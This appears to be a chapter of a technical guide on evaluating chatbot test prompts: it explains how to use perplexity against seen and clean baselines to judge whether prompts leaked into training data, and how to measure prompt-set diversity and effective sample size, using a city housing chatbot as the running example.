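A perplexity of 16 is hard to interpret without knowing the perplexities that the same model gives to text it has seen in training and to text it has not. Li (2023), in *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity*, provided both baselines. Li scored texts with the models under test, GPT-3 and three sizes of Meta's LLaMA, so the method needed their token probabilities but not their training data.

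The first step is to write each test item as the model would receive it in the test, compute its average surprise and average the results over the benchmark. (Li calls this average perplexity, but notes that it is the logarithm.)

Li then builds a "memorised" baseline from text that was probably in the training data. GPT-3's training data included Wikipedia from 2016 to 2019, so its baseline uses articles from that period. LLaMA's baseline uses articles from June to August 2022.

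The "clean" baseline consists of text written after the models came out. Li used Wikipedia articles created in June and July 2023. The creation date matters because a recent version of an old page can still contain sentences from earlier versions, which a model may have been trained on. Li's example is the page on Kanye West, whose 2019 and 2023 versions both describe him as an "American rapper, singer, songwriter, record producer".

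Both baselines must match the benchmark in source, format and length. Source and format affect how predictable a text is whether or not a model has seen it, so encyclopaedia articles can't be fairly compared with tenants' messages, or bare paragraphs with multiple-choice questions. Length matters because the model has little context for the first few tokens of a text, which makes them harder to predict. Li cut the Wikipedia articles to 107 words, the average length of the benchmark passages.

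Finally, Li checked which baseline the benchmark's score was closer to. A score near the memorised baseline suggests that the model has memorised much of the benchmark. If the memorised baseline averages 3.2 bits per token, the clean one 4.0 and the benchmark 3.4, the benchmark is three quarters of the way from clean to memorised:

(clean − benchmark) / (clean − memorised) = (4.0 − 3.4) / (4.0 − 3.2) = 0.75.

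These numbers are invented. A value of 0.75 does not mean that 75% of the items were in the model's training data, because a few heavily memorised items could produce the same average as many slightly memorised ones.

Li applied the method to five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What Li scored | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2, BoolQ and QuAC (reading comprehension) | Wikipedia passages, without the questions and answers | Signs of memorisation in all four models, weakest in the smallest LLaMA |
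| XSum (news summaries) | BBC articles with their summaries | Signs of memorisation in all four models; the largest LLaMA scored XSum below even the memorised baseline |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam) | A small selection of the quizzes from which MMLU drew questions, dated 2017 to 2023 | No clear sign of memorisation |

The reading-comprehension result covers only the passages, because Li could find no new questions and answers to use as a clean baseline. Models trained on Wikipedia had very likely seen those passages, but the result is not evidence that any answers had leaked.

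The XSum result shows that perplexity can fall below the memorised baseline. The model may have seen the XSum articles more often than the baseline articles, or the XSum articles may be easier to predict. Li's comparison cannot separate these explanations.

For MMLU, Li had no pair of baselines and instead looked for a link between a quiz's year and its perplexity, but found none. Li suggests that most of the quizzes were PDF files and may never have entered the training data. This result doesn't show that the rest of MMLU is uncontaminated. Li notes that Meta had reported that over 16% of MMLU's examples were contaminated for a later model, Llama 2.

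A tester who has unpublished text need not rely on dates. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes how OpenAI measured 13 of its models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase, which it had kept out of their training. For the housing chatbot, the city could use old messages to its housing office, with personal details removed, provided that nobody has published them. These messages can come from the same years as the public ones in the memorised baseline, so new slang or recent events would not make one baseline harder to predict than the other.

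### Correcting for text that is easy to predict

Perplexity alone produces many false alarms because a model can easily predict simple text it has never seen (*LLM Dataset Inference*, 2024). Two common corrections come from a 2021 attack on GPT-2, which was the first to extract training data from a language model, according to *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models* (2023).

One correction divides the perplexity, or its logarithm, by the text's length in bits after compression with zlib, a standard program that replaces repeated strings with references to earlier copies. A low ratio suggests that the model memorised the text. Repetition explains the low perplexity of "I love you" written fifty times, which zlib compresses to almost nothing. Memorisation is a more likely explanation when a text has a low perplexity but zlib can barely shorten it.

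The ratio works best for texts of equal length. Compressed length grows with the text while perplexity is an average, so a long prompt can get a low ratio just because it is long. This didn't affect the GPT-2 attack because all its samples were 256 tokens long. For prompts of different lengths, dividing the total surprise by the compressed length makes more sense.

The other correction divides the prompt's perplexity under one model by its perplexity under a second model that has not seen the text, or has memorised less of it:

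calibrated perplexity = perplexity under the first model / perplexity under the second model.

Suppose the target's base model gives a perplexity of 6 to both the deposit question from the city's FAQ and "Where can I pay my rent?" An older model gives them 18 and 7.2, so the ratios of the base model's perplexity to the older model's are 0.33 and 0.83. The rent question is easy for both models, but something in the base model's training seems to have made the FAQ question much easier.

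The second model is hard to choose because almost every general-purpose model was trained on much of the same web text. *LLM Dataset Inference* used models trained on other material, such as text generated by GPT models or text with a free licence. The GPT-2 attack used smaller versions of GPT-2, on the assumption that they had memorised less of the same data. Either kind of second model is likely to be weaker and to give most texts a higher perplexity, so a ratio below 1 doesn't by itself show that the first model has seen the text. The tester has to compare it with the same ratio for the seen and clean baselines. A low ratio is also evidence only about the first model, so if that is Olmo and the chatbot runs on a different model, it doesn't show what the chatbot's model has seen.

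Both corrections greatly improved the attack. The researchers had GPT-2 generate text, ranked it by each score and checked 100 high-ranking samples per score. When GPT-2 wrote with no web text to start from, 9 of the 100 samples chosen by perplexity alone were memorised, compared with 59 for the zlib ratio and 41 for the comparison with the smallest GPT-2. But *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models* (2023) found that zlib only marginally improved the ranking of possible continuations of a text. GPT-2's output in the attack was full of repeated phrases, which zlib detects. Test prompts written by people rarely have such repetition, so comparison with a second model is probably the more useful correction for them.

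### A procedure for scoring prompts

1. **Fix the reference model.** Use the target's own base model if it is available and otherwise an open base model, preferably one with a searchable corpus. Record the exact version, and use it for every prompt and baseline text.

2. **Score the prompt alone.** Leave out the answer, any standing instructions to the chatbot and the hidden markers that chat software puts around a message. These markers are the same every time, so a model that knows them finds them highly predictable. Twelve marker tokens with almost no surprise would lower the parrot prompt's perplexity from 16 to about 2. If a prompt contains a pasted document, score the document separately, because a long familiar lease could hide a new question. A published answer also needs its own score, computed as a continuation of the prompt.

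3. **Average over the fillings of a template.** Gonen and colleagues combined each instruction with 1,000 different inputs and averaged the perplexities, so that one odd input could not decide the result. The same works for a housing template with slots for names and streets.

4. **Store the total surprise, the number of tokens and the number of bytes.** Every score in this section except the zlib ratio can be calculated from these. When averaging over a set, average the surprise per token and not the perplexity, which a few very unpredictable prompts can dominate.

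5. **Build the two baselines.** For the housing chatbot, the seen baseline could be 200 tenants' questions from public forums that turn up in the reference model's training corpus. The clean baseline could be 200 unpublished messages, or messages written after the reference model's training ended. Match both to the prompts in language, style and length.

Short prompts need particular care because a single rare word can change the score. If one token in "Is my rent late" had a probability of 1/1,024 instead of 1/8, the perplexity would rise from 3.4 to 11.3. The same change in a 40-token prompt with the same average surprise would raise it only to 3.8. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) studies how the average surprise of a text settles as the text grows longer, but most chatbot prompts are far too short to benefit much from this. If the surprise of individual tokens has a standard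 deviation of 3 bits, and the tokens are roughly independent, the average over ten tokens has a standard error of about 0.95 bits, which is enough to nearly double or halve the perplexity.

One remedy is to ignore the opening tokens. *Ask a Local* (2025), which presents a method for detecting false statements, leaves out up to five tokens at the start of a question when it puts different models' scores on a common scale, because those tokens often have high perplexity. In a ten-token prompt, that could discard half the tokens. It is better to keep them all, compare the prompt with baseline texts of about the same length, and judge very short prompts as a group.

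The tester can then set a cut-off from the spread of scores in the two baselines. A cautious choice is the score that only 5% of the seen texts exceed. Suppose 10 of the 200 seen questions score above it, and 70 of the 200 clean ones do too. With this cut-off, the tester would wrongly accept 5% of old prompts and recognise only 35% of new ones.

The chance that an accepted prompt is new also depends on how many of the candidates were new. If 100 of 200 candidates are new to the reference model, about 35 new prompts and 5 old ones will pass. If only 20 are new, about 7 new prompts and 9 old ones will pass, so most accepted prompts will be old. If the two baselines overlap so much that hardly any clean texts pass, the tester should stop sorting individual prompts and report only where the set's average lies between the baselines.

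Prompts below the cut-off need not be discarded, because some will be ordinary questions that nobody has published, and a test of everyday performance needs those too. Searching the reference model's corpus or the web for copies can identify some of the prompts that have leaked.

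## Does high perplexity show that a prompt is new?

A tester who accepts every prompt above a perplexity cut-off is relying on an inference with two premises:

1. If a model trains on a text, the text becomes predictable to that model.
2. This prompt is unpredictable.

It would follow that the model did not train on this prompt. The logic is fine, but the first premise is too strong. Training on a text makes it more predictable than it would otherwise have been, and it may still be hard to predict. In bits per token,

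surprise = difficulty − training effect.

Difficulty is the average surprise that the text would have under an otherwise identical model that never trained on it. The training effect is the amount by which training on the text lowered that surprise. A tester can measure only the surprise. These four prompts and their numbers are invented:

| Prompt | In the training data? | Difficulty | Training effect | Surprise | Perplexity |
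|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Can my landlord raise my rent?" | No | 3 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| The deposit question from the city's FAQ | Yes, on many pages | 4 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| "My flatmate's iguana ate the skirting board. Who pays?" | No | 5 | 0 | 5 | 32 |
| "landlord wnt giv bak depsit wot now" | Yes, in one forum post | 5.2 | 0.2 | 5 | 32 |

The model trained on only one of the first two prompts, yet both have the same perplexity. The same is true of the last two. So neither high nor low perplexity proves whether the model has seen a prompt. High perplexity can still be evidence that a prompt is new, but the strength of that evidence depends on how much of the variation in perplexity comes from training rather than difficulty.

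### Predictable text with no source

In *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) tested whether highly predictable stretches of a model's output are copies of its training data. They used Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose training corpus, the Pile, anyone can search. For each of four subjects, they took 40 Wikipedia articles from the Pile, picked a random passage of 20 to 40 tokens from each, and had the model continue every passage five times, for a total of 800 continuations.

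They then looked for runs of at least six tokens in which every token had a probability of 0.9 or more. They calculated these probabilities at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens even likelier. If only two tokens are possible, a probability of 0.9 at this temperature corresponds to about 0.82 at a temperature of 1. The runs averaged 12 to 14 tokens. The researchers searched the Pile for exact copies of every sequence of six consecutive tokens in each run.

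| Subject | Windows | At least one copy | More than 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 988 | 67% | 50% |
| Cryptography | 1,336 | 38% | 14% |
| Genetics | 1,337 | 36% | 17% |
| Nuclear physics | 1,040 | 25% | 8% |
| All | 4,701 | 41% | about 21% |

Most of these very predictable windows had no exact copy in the corpus. Wuhrmann and colleagues attribute the high figure for drugs to long drug names and to the many biomedical papers in the Pile. Even for drugs, most of the matching windows were stock phrases with more than 50 copies, so a match rarely identified a particular document. For genetics, the share of matches stayed between 28% and 36% across seven sizes of Pythia, and between 31% and 36% across six temperatures.

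The 41% could be too low because Pythia and the search tool divide text into tokens differently, so the search may have missed some copies. The search also found only exact copies, so a window that differed from the corpus by one comma counted as unmatched. The figure could also be too high because the starting passages came from the Pile, and 21% of the windows repeated part of their starting passage. A model can predict such a repetition from that passage, whatever it was trained on. The windows overlap (a run of 13 tokens yields eight of them), so there are far fewer than 4,701 independent cases.

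Two features of the design matter more for test prompts. First, the windows were predictable given the text before them, whereas a tester scores a prompt on its own. No window could have a perplexity above 1.11 in context, but the genetics windows had a perplexity of about 8.5 when scored alone. Second, the main results show that low perplexity does not guarantee a match, but they cannot show whether it makes one more likely because they include no hard-to-predict windows for comparison.

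Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) made that comparison on different data in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*. They gave ordinary writing tasks to chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google and searched 10 terabytes of web text for 50-character strings from the replies. The strings they found online had a median perplexity of 281.9, compared with 369.6 for the strings they did not find.

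So predictable wording is more likely to exist elsewhere, but the difference is only log₂(369.6/281.9), or about 0.39 bits per token. Fifty characters make roughly 12 to 17 tokens. If the surprise of individual tokens again has a standard deviation of 3 bits, averages over strings this short vary by about 0.8 bits by chance. A random online string would then have lower perplexity than a random string from the others only about 63% of the time. Some strings are also harder to predict than others, which would bring this closer to 50%.

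A match also doesn't always mean that the model memorised the string. One of the matches was "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", which a chatbot could easily produce without copying it. But some of the overlap probably comes from memory, because the chatbots reproduced almost twice as much web text in news articles about events from before their training ended as in articles about later events.

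### Unpredictable for other reasons

A typing error can make an old prompt look new. A ten-token question with an average surprise of 4 bits has a perplexity of 16. If the writer misspells one word, the tokeniser may split it into three tokens instead of one. If those three tokens have a total surprise of 20 bits where the correct word had 4, the average rises to 56/12, or about 4.7 bits, and the perplexity to about 25. A misspelt copy of an FAQ question could therefore pass a cut-off that the original fails.

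Dialect probably has a similar effect. "Ma landlord's no gien us ma deposit back" is an ordinary complaint in Scots, but a model trained mostly on standard English is likely to give it a low probability. A tester who picks the prompts with the highest perplexity will pick many like this one. If the chatbot then does badly, the tester may conclude that it cannot handle new questions when its real problem is with Scots, which needs a different remedy.

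Unfamiliar subjects can also raise perplexity, though it is easy to blame unfamiliarity too quickly. Le Quang, Cao Van and colleagues (2026), in *XREPOTEST*, present a benchmark in which models write tests for existing software. To estimate whether models had trained on the software projects involved, they calculated the perplexity of the projects' own test code under two code models:

| Reference model | Go | Rust | PHP | Julia | Ruby |
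|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-Coder-9B | 3.8 | 5.8 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 26.9 |
| Codestral-22B | 3.5 | 6.1 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 32.7 |

Le Quang and colleagues infer that the models saw much less Ruby test code in training. But they also describe Julia as a relatively low-resource language, and its perplexity is close to PHP's. All the projects, including the Ruby ones, are public and have at least 500 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, so the models may well have trained on them. The text itself may explain the difference. For example, RSpec, the test framework used for the Ruby projects, has programmers describe each test in plain English, which may be harder to predict than code.

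The researchers also conclude that all the perplexities, the lowest of which is 3.5, are high enough to suggest a low risk of leakage. That is hard to judge without a baseline. HumanEval, a programming test that has been public since 2021, had a perplexity of 3.1 under Codestral, not far below the 3.5 for Go. A baseline would need to include, for each language, code that the models had definitely seen and code that they definitely had not.

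Perplexity also depends on whether a person or a model wrote the text. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, compared human and model-written answers to the same questions. Under Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, the median perplexity was:

- 1.32 for its own answers
- 2.60 for answers by other models of similar size
- 7.04 for human answers

The models generated their answers for the study, so those answers cannot have been in Llama's training data. The human answers may well have been, because they came from Dolly, a public dataset released in 2023, the year before Llama 3.1. The human answers therefore had the highest perplexity even though they were the ones Llama was most likely to have seen. Length may explain part of the gap in perplexity, because the models' answers were about three times as long as the human ones, and tokens are easier to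 predict when more text precedes them.

The gap between human and model-written text also varies with the reference model. Kang and colleagues had models imitate the users in WildChat conversations and calculated the perplexity of both the real and the imitated messages:

| Reference model | Real users' messages | Its own imitations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, chat version | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, base version | 3.8 | 5.4 |
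| Llama-3.1-8B, chat version | 5.3 | 9.5 |
| Mistral-24B, chat version | 4.1 | 7.0 |

Only the first of these models would make the human messages look newer. The choice of model mattered even more on Reddit, where the same human comments had a perplexity of 13 under the base version of Qwen3-14B and 86 under the chat version.

A single perplexity cut-off for a set that mixes human and model-written prompts could therefore sort them largely by author. Depending on the model used to calculate perplexity, it would keep mostly the human prompts or mostly the model-written ones.

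### Text that stays unpredictable after training

A text that appears once among trillions of tokens may have only a small effect on a model. Singh's models still chose the wrong answer most of the time after 64 exposures. Kocyigit and colleagues detected the effect of a single copy, but only by averaging over many test items. That effect is much harder to detect in the perplexity of one prompt.

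A simple model shows why. Suppose that the average surprise of comparable unseen prompts follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that training on a prompt lowers its surprise by δ. The AUC for telling seen prompts from unseen ones by their perplexity is then

AUC = Φ( δ / (σ√2) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing. If the tester averages over k independent prompts, all seen or all unseen, σ shrinks by a factor of √k. With σ = 1 bit, the formula gives:

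| Training effect δ | One prompt | Average of 10 | Average of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 bits | 56% | 67% | 92% |
| 0.5 bits | 64% | 87% | over 99% |
| 1 bit | 76% | 99% | over 99% |

Perplexity averaged over a whole benchmark may therefore reveal that a model trained on it, even if the perplexity of any single prompt is almost no evidence either way. But averaging also makes differences in difficulty easier to detect. If the prompts in one set are 0.2 bits harder to predict than the baseline texts because more of them contain typing errors, the difference will show up in an average over 100 prompts as reliably as a training effect of 0.2 bits would.

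The measured results are consistent with this. The AUC of 78.5% for Min-K% was for whole datasets, and a single prompt gives the method much less data. CoDeC probably did much better because it subtracts two scores for the same text, which cancels out much of the effect of the text's difficulty.

Exact copies in the training data may also explain little of the variation in perplexity. Gonen and colleagues looked up 108 instructions in OPT's training data and found no exact copy of 99 of them. Differences in perplexity among those 99 must have had other causes, such as similar phrases in the training data or simpler wording.

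Other signs of memorisation do not always agree with perplexity. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeReviewQA*, examined benchmarks in which a model has to revise a piece of code in response to a reviewer's comment. Besides perplexity, they measured 5-gram accuracy. For this, a program stops at five points in each item and checks whether the model continues with exactly the right five tokens. These are the results under the base model Llama-3.1-70B:

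| Benchmark | Perplexity | 5-gram accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CodeReviewer (2022) | 4.1 | 28.1% |
| CodeReview-New (2024) | 4.4 | 40.3% |
| CodeReviewQA, original format | 4.5 | 40.3% |
| CodeReviewQA, multiple-choice format | 6.0 | 25.1% |

The model has lower perplexity on CodeReviewer than on CodeReview-New, which suggests it is more familiar with CodeReviewer, but its higher 5-gram accuracy on CodeReview-New suggests it has memorised more of that dataset. A second model, Qwen2.5-72B, showed the same pattern. Lin and colleagues suggest that the older reviews shaped the model's general expectations early in training, while the model saw the newer ones late enough to retain their exact words.

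The higher 5-gram accuracy on CodeReview-New may have a simpler explanation than memorisation. Each item contains the code before and after the revision, so the model can predict much of the second version by copying the first. If the revisions in CodeReview-New are smaller, the model can copy more. The difference in perplexity is also small, about 0.1 bits per token.

The two measures can also diverge because they measure different things. For example, one text might have 2 bits of surprise at every token, while another alternates long runs of boilerplate at 0 bits with equally long runs of unusual text at 4.2 bits. The second text has the higher perplexity (4.3 against 4), yet a model could reproduce nearly half of its five-token sequences exactly. A text with high perplexity can therefore still contain passages that the model has memorized.

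The last row of the table shows that a change of format can raise perplexity even when the source material is no newer. When Lin and colleagues turned the same code reviews into multiple-choice questions with newly written wrong answers, the perplexity rose from 4.5 to 6.0. The researchers acknowledge that a model could still benefit from having learned what the reviews mean. A perplexity score could also easily miss that a prompt is new, as with the earlier question about the vanished flatmate, which combines ordinary words in a new pattern.

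### Surprising prompts may also be harder

If the housing chatbot does worse on high-perplexity prompts than on low-perplexity ones, it may have memorised answers to the familiar prompts, or it may have trouble with unusual wording.

In 2022, Gonen and colleagues found evidence that an instruction's wording affects a model's accuracy. They tested many phrasings of the same instruction, including several for AG News, where the model sorts news articles by topic. OPT-175B scored 40.9% when the instruction was "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% when it was "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" For each task, they calculated the correlation between an instruction's perplexity and the model's accuracy. A negative correlation means that more predictable instructions tended to work better.

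| Task | OPT-175B | Bloom-176B |
|---|---|---|
| AG News: topic of a news article | −0.77 | −0.44 |
| DBpedia: topic of an encyclopaedia entry | −0.51 | −0.35 |
| Emotion: emotion in a short text | −0.30 | −0.48 |
| Newspop: topic of a news item | −0.20 | −0.59 |
| CoLA: whether a sentence is grammatical | −0.04 | −0.25 |
| IMDB: whether a film review is positive | 0.14 | −0.08 |
| Tweet Offensive: whether a tweet is offensive | 0.18 | −0.20 |

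OPT's rank correlations, which compare only the order of the instructions, were −0.81 for AG News and 0.20 for IMDB. OPT averaged 86% on IMDB and 58% on AG News, so wording could make less difference on IMDB.

Choosing low-perplexity instructions raised scores by an average of 1.8 percentage points for OPT and 2.3 for Bloom. These gains are a better guide to how much surprising wording lowers scores than the correlations, which do not measure the size of the effect. The effect may therefore be modest on most tasks, though it can be large, as on AG News. The experiment also varied only the instruction and kept the task the same, while the prompts in a chatbot test differ in what they ask.

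OPT and Bloom were not trained to follow instructions, and current chatbots may handle odd phrasing much better. There is little evidence from newer models. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) asked models about statistics for the US population, such as how likely a person aged 16 is to have used marijuana. To look for memorised questions, they compared the model's score with each question's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the question was to the model. They report no relation for Llama 3 8B or Phi-4.

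This does not repeat the 2022 experiment, because the questions came from fixed templates and the researchers did not test different wordings of the same question. The models also did badly on most of the tasks, so any effect would be hard to detect. The detailed appendix reports only that there was no positive correlation, but memorisation and an effect of wording would both produce a negative one.

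Le Quang and colleagues tested more recent models. Ruby, the language with by far the highest perplexity, also had the lowest pass rate for 10 of the 14 models. The tests that Claude 4.5 Sonnet generated, for instance, passed for 6% of the Ruby functions and for 13% to 27% of the functions in the other languages. But GPT-5.2 did as well on Ruby as on Go, and better than on the other three languages. Five languages are too few to establish a correlation, and writing tests for Ruby projects could be harder for reasons unrelated to perplexity. Testers should therefore check whether wording affects the chatbot they are testing.

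### A band instead of a minimum

Requiring a minimum perplexity sets no upper limit on how strange a prompt can be, and the easiest way for prompt writers to meet the requirement is to use odd words. For example, "By what date must my lessor disgorge the sum I lodged?" would probably pass, but it is still the FAQ's question about when a landlord must return a deposit.

A tester can discourage this by accepting only prompts whose scores fall between two limits. The lower limit can be the cut-off described earlier, which only 5% of the seen baseline texts exceed. The upper limit can be the score that only 5% of the clean baseline texts exceed. In the earlier example, 70 of the 200 clean texts were above the lower limit, and the upper limit removes 10 of those, leaving 60. A prompt above the upper limit is stranger than nearly everything residents send, so it may well be garbled or contrived.

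Automatically rejecting prompts above the upper limit would remove many that are in dialect or poorly spelled, and the people who write such messages need the chatbot to work too. A person should instead read the prompts above the limit and keep any that a resident could plausibly send. It also helps to set separate bands for different kinds of text, each with baselines that match the prompts in dialect, spelling and whether a person or a model wrote them. The city's old messages could supply baselines for standard English, Scots and hurried typing on a phone, but model-written prompts need model-written baselines.

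Prompts inside the perplexity band can still be old, especially if they appeared only once in the model's training data, so searching a corpus or the web for the prompt and its answer is still necessary.

The tester can then separate the effect of newness from the effect of wording by varying both. Suppose the testers choose 200 situations whose answers are on public web pages and 200 that housing staff have made up, and write a plain and a surprising prompt for each. The chatbot's invented scores are:

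| | Plain wording | Surprising wording |
|---|---|---|
| Published situations | 95% | 88% |
| New situations | 84% | 77% |

A tester who compared only plain prompts about published situations with surprising prompts about new ones would find an 18-point drop and might attribute all of it to leaked answers. In the full table, 7 points come from the wording and 11 from the situations. For the plain prompts, the 11-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of about ±6 points. With only 50 situations of each kind, the interval would be about ±12 points, too wide to rule out no difference.

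Leaked answers may not explain the 11-point gap, because the new situations could be harder. To check this, the tester can send the same prompts to a model that finished training before the web pages appeared. If that model also does about 11 points worse on the new situations, difficulty is the more likely explanation.

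## Diversity: how different the prompts are from one another

A set of prompts can be entirely new to a chatbot and still ask it much the same thing 200 times. Prompts can differ in several ways, and most measures of diversity detect only some of them. Take the invented message "My landlord kept my deposit. What can I do?" Each prompt below changes mainly one thing about it:

| What differs | Prompt |
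|---|---|
| Wording | "The owner won't hand back my deposit. What are my options?" |
| Sentence form | "What can I do about my landlord keeping my deposit?" |
| Speaker | "I'm a caseworker. My client's landlord kept her deposit. What can she do?" |
| Situation | "My landlord kept my deposit because I moved out two days late. What can I do?" |
| Topic | "My landlord raised my rent. What can I do?" |

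Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, distinguish more broadly between form (how to say something) and content (what to say). They observe that people can easily vary the form while keeping the content fixed, but can hardly vary the content without changing the form. Varied wording is therefore weak evidence of varied content.

### Measures of wording and form

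The simplest measure counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words:

distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams.

Self-BLEU compares each prompt with the rest of the set. It uses BLEU, the translation score from the contamination experiments, here on a scale from 0 to 1. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) gives the formula for a set S:

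self-BLEU(S) = (1/|S|) × Σ BLEU(s, all the other prompts in S).

A high self-BLEU means that the prompts share many phrases, so a lower score indicates more diversity.

*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) recommends a faster alternative. A program joins all the texts, compresses them with gzip, and calculates

compression ratio = original size / compressed size.

Like zlib, gzip shortens repeated strings, so repetition raises the compression ratio. Replacing every word with its part of speech before compression makes the ratio measure repetition in sentence form. For example, "Can my landlord keep my deposit?" and "Can my landlord raise my rent?" become the same sequence of parts of speech.

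Length distorts several of these measures, because a longer text repeats more common words. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* adds the scores for distinct-1 through distinct-4, so the maximum is 4. News articles averaging 452 words scored 2.64, while the first three sentences of the same articles scored 3.04. Self-BLEU depended much less on length. To compare a set of 1,000 prompts with one of 200, a tester should draw 200 at random from the larger set and check that prompts in both sets are about the same length.

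### Measures of meaning

Mean embedding distance is the average of 1 − similarity over all pairs of prompts, where similarity is usually the cosine of the angle between the two prompts' embeddings. A variant, the Chamfer distance, averages only the distance from each prompt to its nearest neighbour.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrow an idea from ecology, where researchers express the diversity of a forest as an effective number of species. They put the similarities between all n prompts in a table K, with 1 for identical prompts and 0 for unrelated ones, and find the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of K/n. The eigenvalues are never negative and add up to 1, so they can play the part of the species' shares:

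Vendi score = exp( −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ ).

The score is n if all the prompts are unrelated and 1 if they are all the same.

Finally, a person or a model can sort the prompts into classes that mean the same thing, and count the classes.

Three invented sets of four prompts show how the measures differ:

- **Copies:** "How do I get my deposit back?" twice and "Can I keep a dog here?" twice.
- **Paraphrases:** the same two questions once each, plus "What steps will recover the money I paid upfront?" and "Does this building allow dogs?"
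- **Template:** "Can my landlord keep my deposit?", "Can my landlord raise my rent?", "Can my landlord enter my flat?" and "Can my landlord ban my dog?"

Suppose the embeddings give two paraphrases a similarity of 0.8, a deposit question and a dog question 0, and any two template prompts 0.3 because of their shared wording. For the copies, K has 1s within each pair and 0s elsewhere. The eigenvalues of K/4 are 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0. Their entropy is ln 2, so the Vendi score is exactly 2.

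| Measure | Copies | Paraphrases | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Self-BLEU, single words and pairs (lower is more diverse) | 1.00 | 0 | 0.52 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Vendi score | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Classes of meaning | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Paraphrasing makes both wording measures rate two questions in two wordings each as more diverse than four different questions (the template set). It would distort the compression ratio too, because gzip finds only repeated strings, but four short prompts are too little text for gzip to give a useful figure. Mean embedding distance also ranks the paraphrases higher, though narrowly, because four of the six pairs lie far apart and outweigh the two close ones. With paraphrasing, the Vendi score rises from 2 to 2.8 but is still higher for the template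 set. Only the number of classes stays at 2, if whoever sorts the prompts recognises the paraphrases.

Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, ran a similar test on real sentences. In sets of four sentences, they replaced two with paraphrases of the other two. The average nearest-neighbour distance fell from 20.1 to 3.1 and the Vendi score from 2.01 to 1.60, while distinct-4 fell only from 93.0% to 90.9%. Nearest-neighbour distance detects duplicates very well, but a set that contains 500 different questions twice each scores 0, the same as 1,000 copies of one question.

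Friedman and Dieng point out that mean distance also becomes less sensitive as a set grows more diverse. For a large set split equally between k unrelated topics, it is about 1 − 1/k, so going from 10 topics to 20 raises it only from 0.90 to 0.95, while the Vendi score doubles. The Vendi score also reflects how evenly the prompts are distributed. If 90 prompts repeat the deposit question and 10 repeat the dog question, the set has two classes but a Vendi score of only 1.4.

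The tester can choose any suitable definition of similarity, including one that ignores the text. Suppose 160 of the 200 housing prompts come from tenants, 20 from landlords and 20 from caseworkers. If two prompts count as identical when they come from the same kind of speaker and as unrelated otherwise, the Vendi score is 1.9, which means the set is about as varied as one split equally between two kinds of speaker.

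In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures on sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. They varied the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over them, or how far apart the topics were, and checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. They advise against mean pairwise distance, the most popular measure. Graph entropy, which builds a network from the embeddings, did best, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. The Vendi score, their second choice for general use, reached 0.77. The results also depend on the embedding model, and the measures could not detect diversity of topic when they used a model trained to detect writing style.

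### How near-copies shrink the sample

A set with little diversity also costs a tester precision, by the design effect described earlier. That formula follows from how the results vary together. If the results of n independent prompts each have variance v, their average has variance v/n. In clusters of m prompts whose results correlate at r, each result also has a covariance of rv with the m − 1 others, which multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (m − 1)r. A smaller number of independent prompts would give the same variance:

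effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

With 1,000 prompts in clusters of 20 and a within-cluster correlation of r = 0.5, the effective sample size is 1,000/10.5, or about 95. If the chatbot scores 90%, the 95% confidence interval is ±6 points, compared with ±1.9 for 1,000 independent prompts.

However many paraphrases the tester adds to the example's 50 clusters, the effective sample size can't exceed 50/0.5 = 100. Spreading the same 1,000 prompts over 500 situations, with two wordings each, would raise it to 667.

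Even a weak correlation between prompts in the same cluster makes a set much less informative when the clusters are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that with 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, a set gives as much information as a set of independent prompts 29% of its size.

In practice, correlations between related questions vary widely. Miller found that the correct standard error on MGSM, which puts 250 maths questions into ten languages each, was 1.88 times the naive one. That implies a correlation of about 0.28, so the 2,500 items give about as much information as 700 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and results within a rule correlate at about 0.9. Its roughly 5,000 questions therefore give about as much information as 130 independent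 ones. Correcting for this widens the confidence interval for a score of 75% from ±1.2 points to ±7.5, and the benchmark can no longer separate three leading models whose scores lie within a point of each other.

A tester with real results doesn't need to estimate r, because Miller's formula works directly from the scores:

clustered SE = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) ),

where SE is the ordinary standard error, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different prompts i and j in the same cluster. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that such corrections need about 50 clusters, since with fewer they tend to understate the uncertainty.

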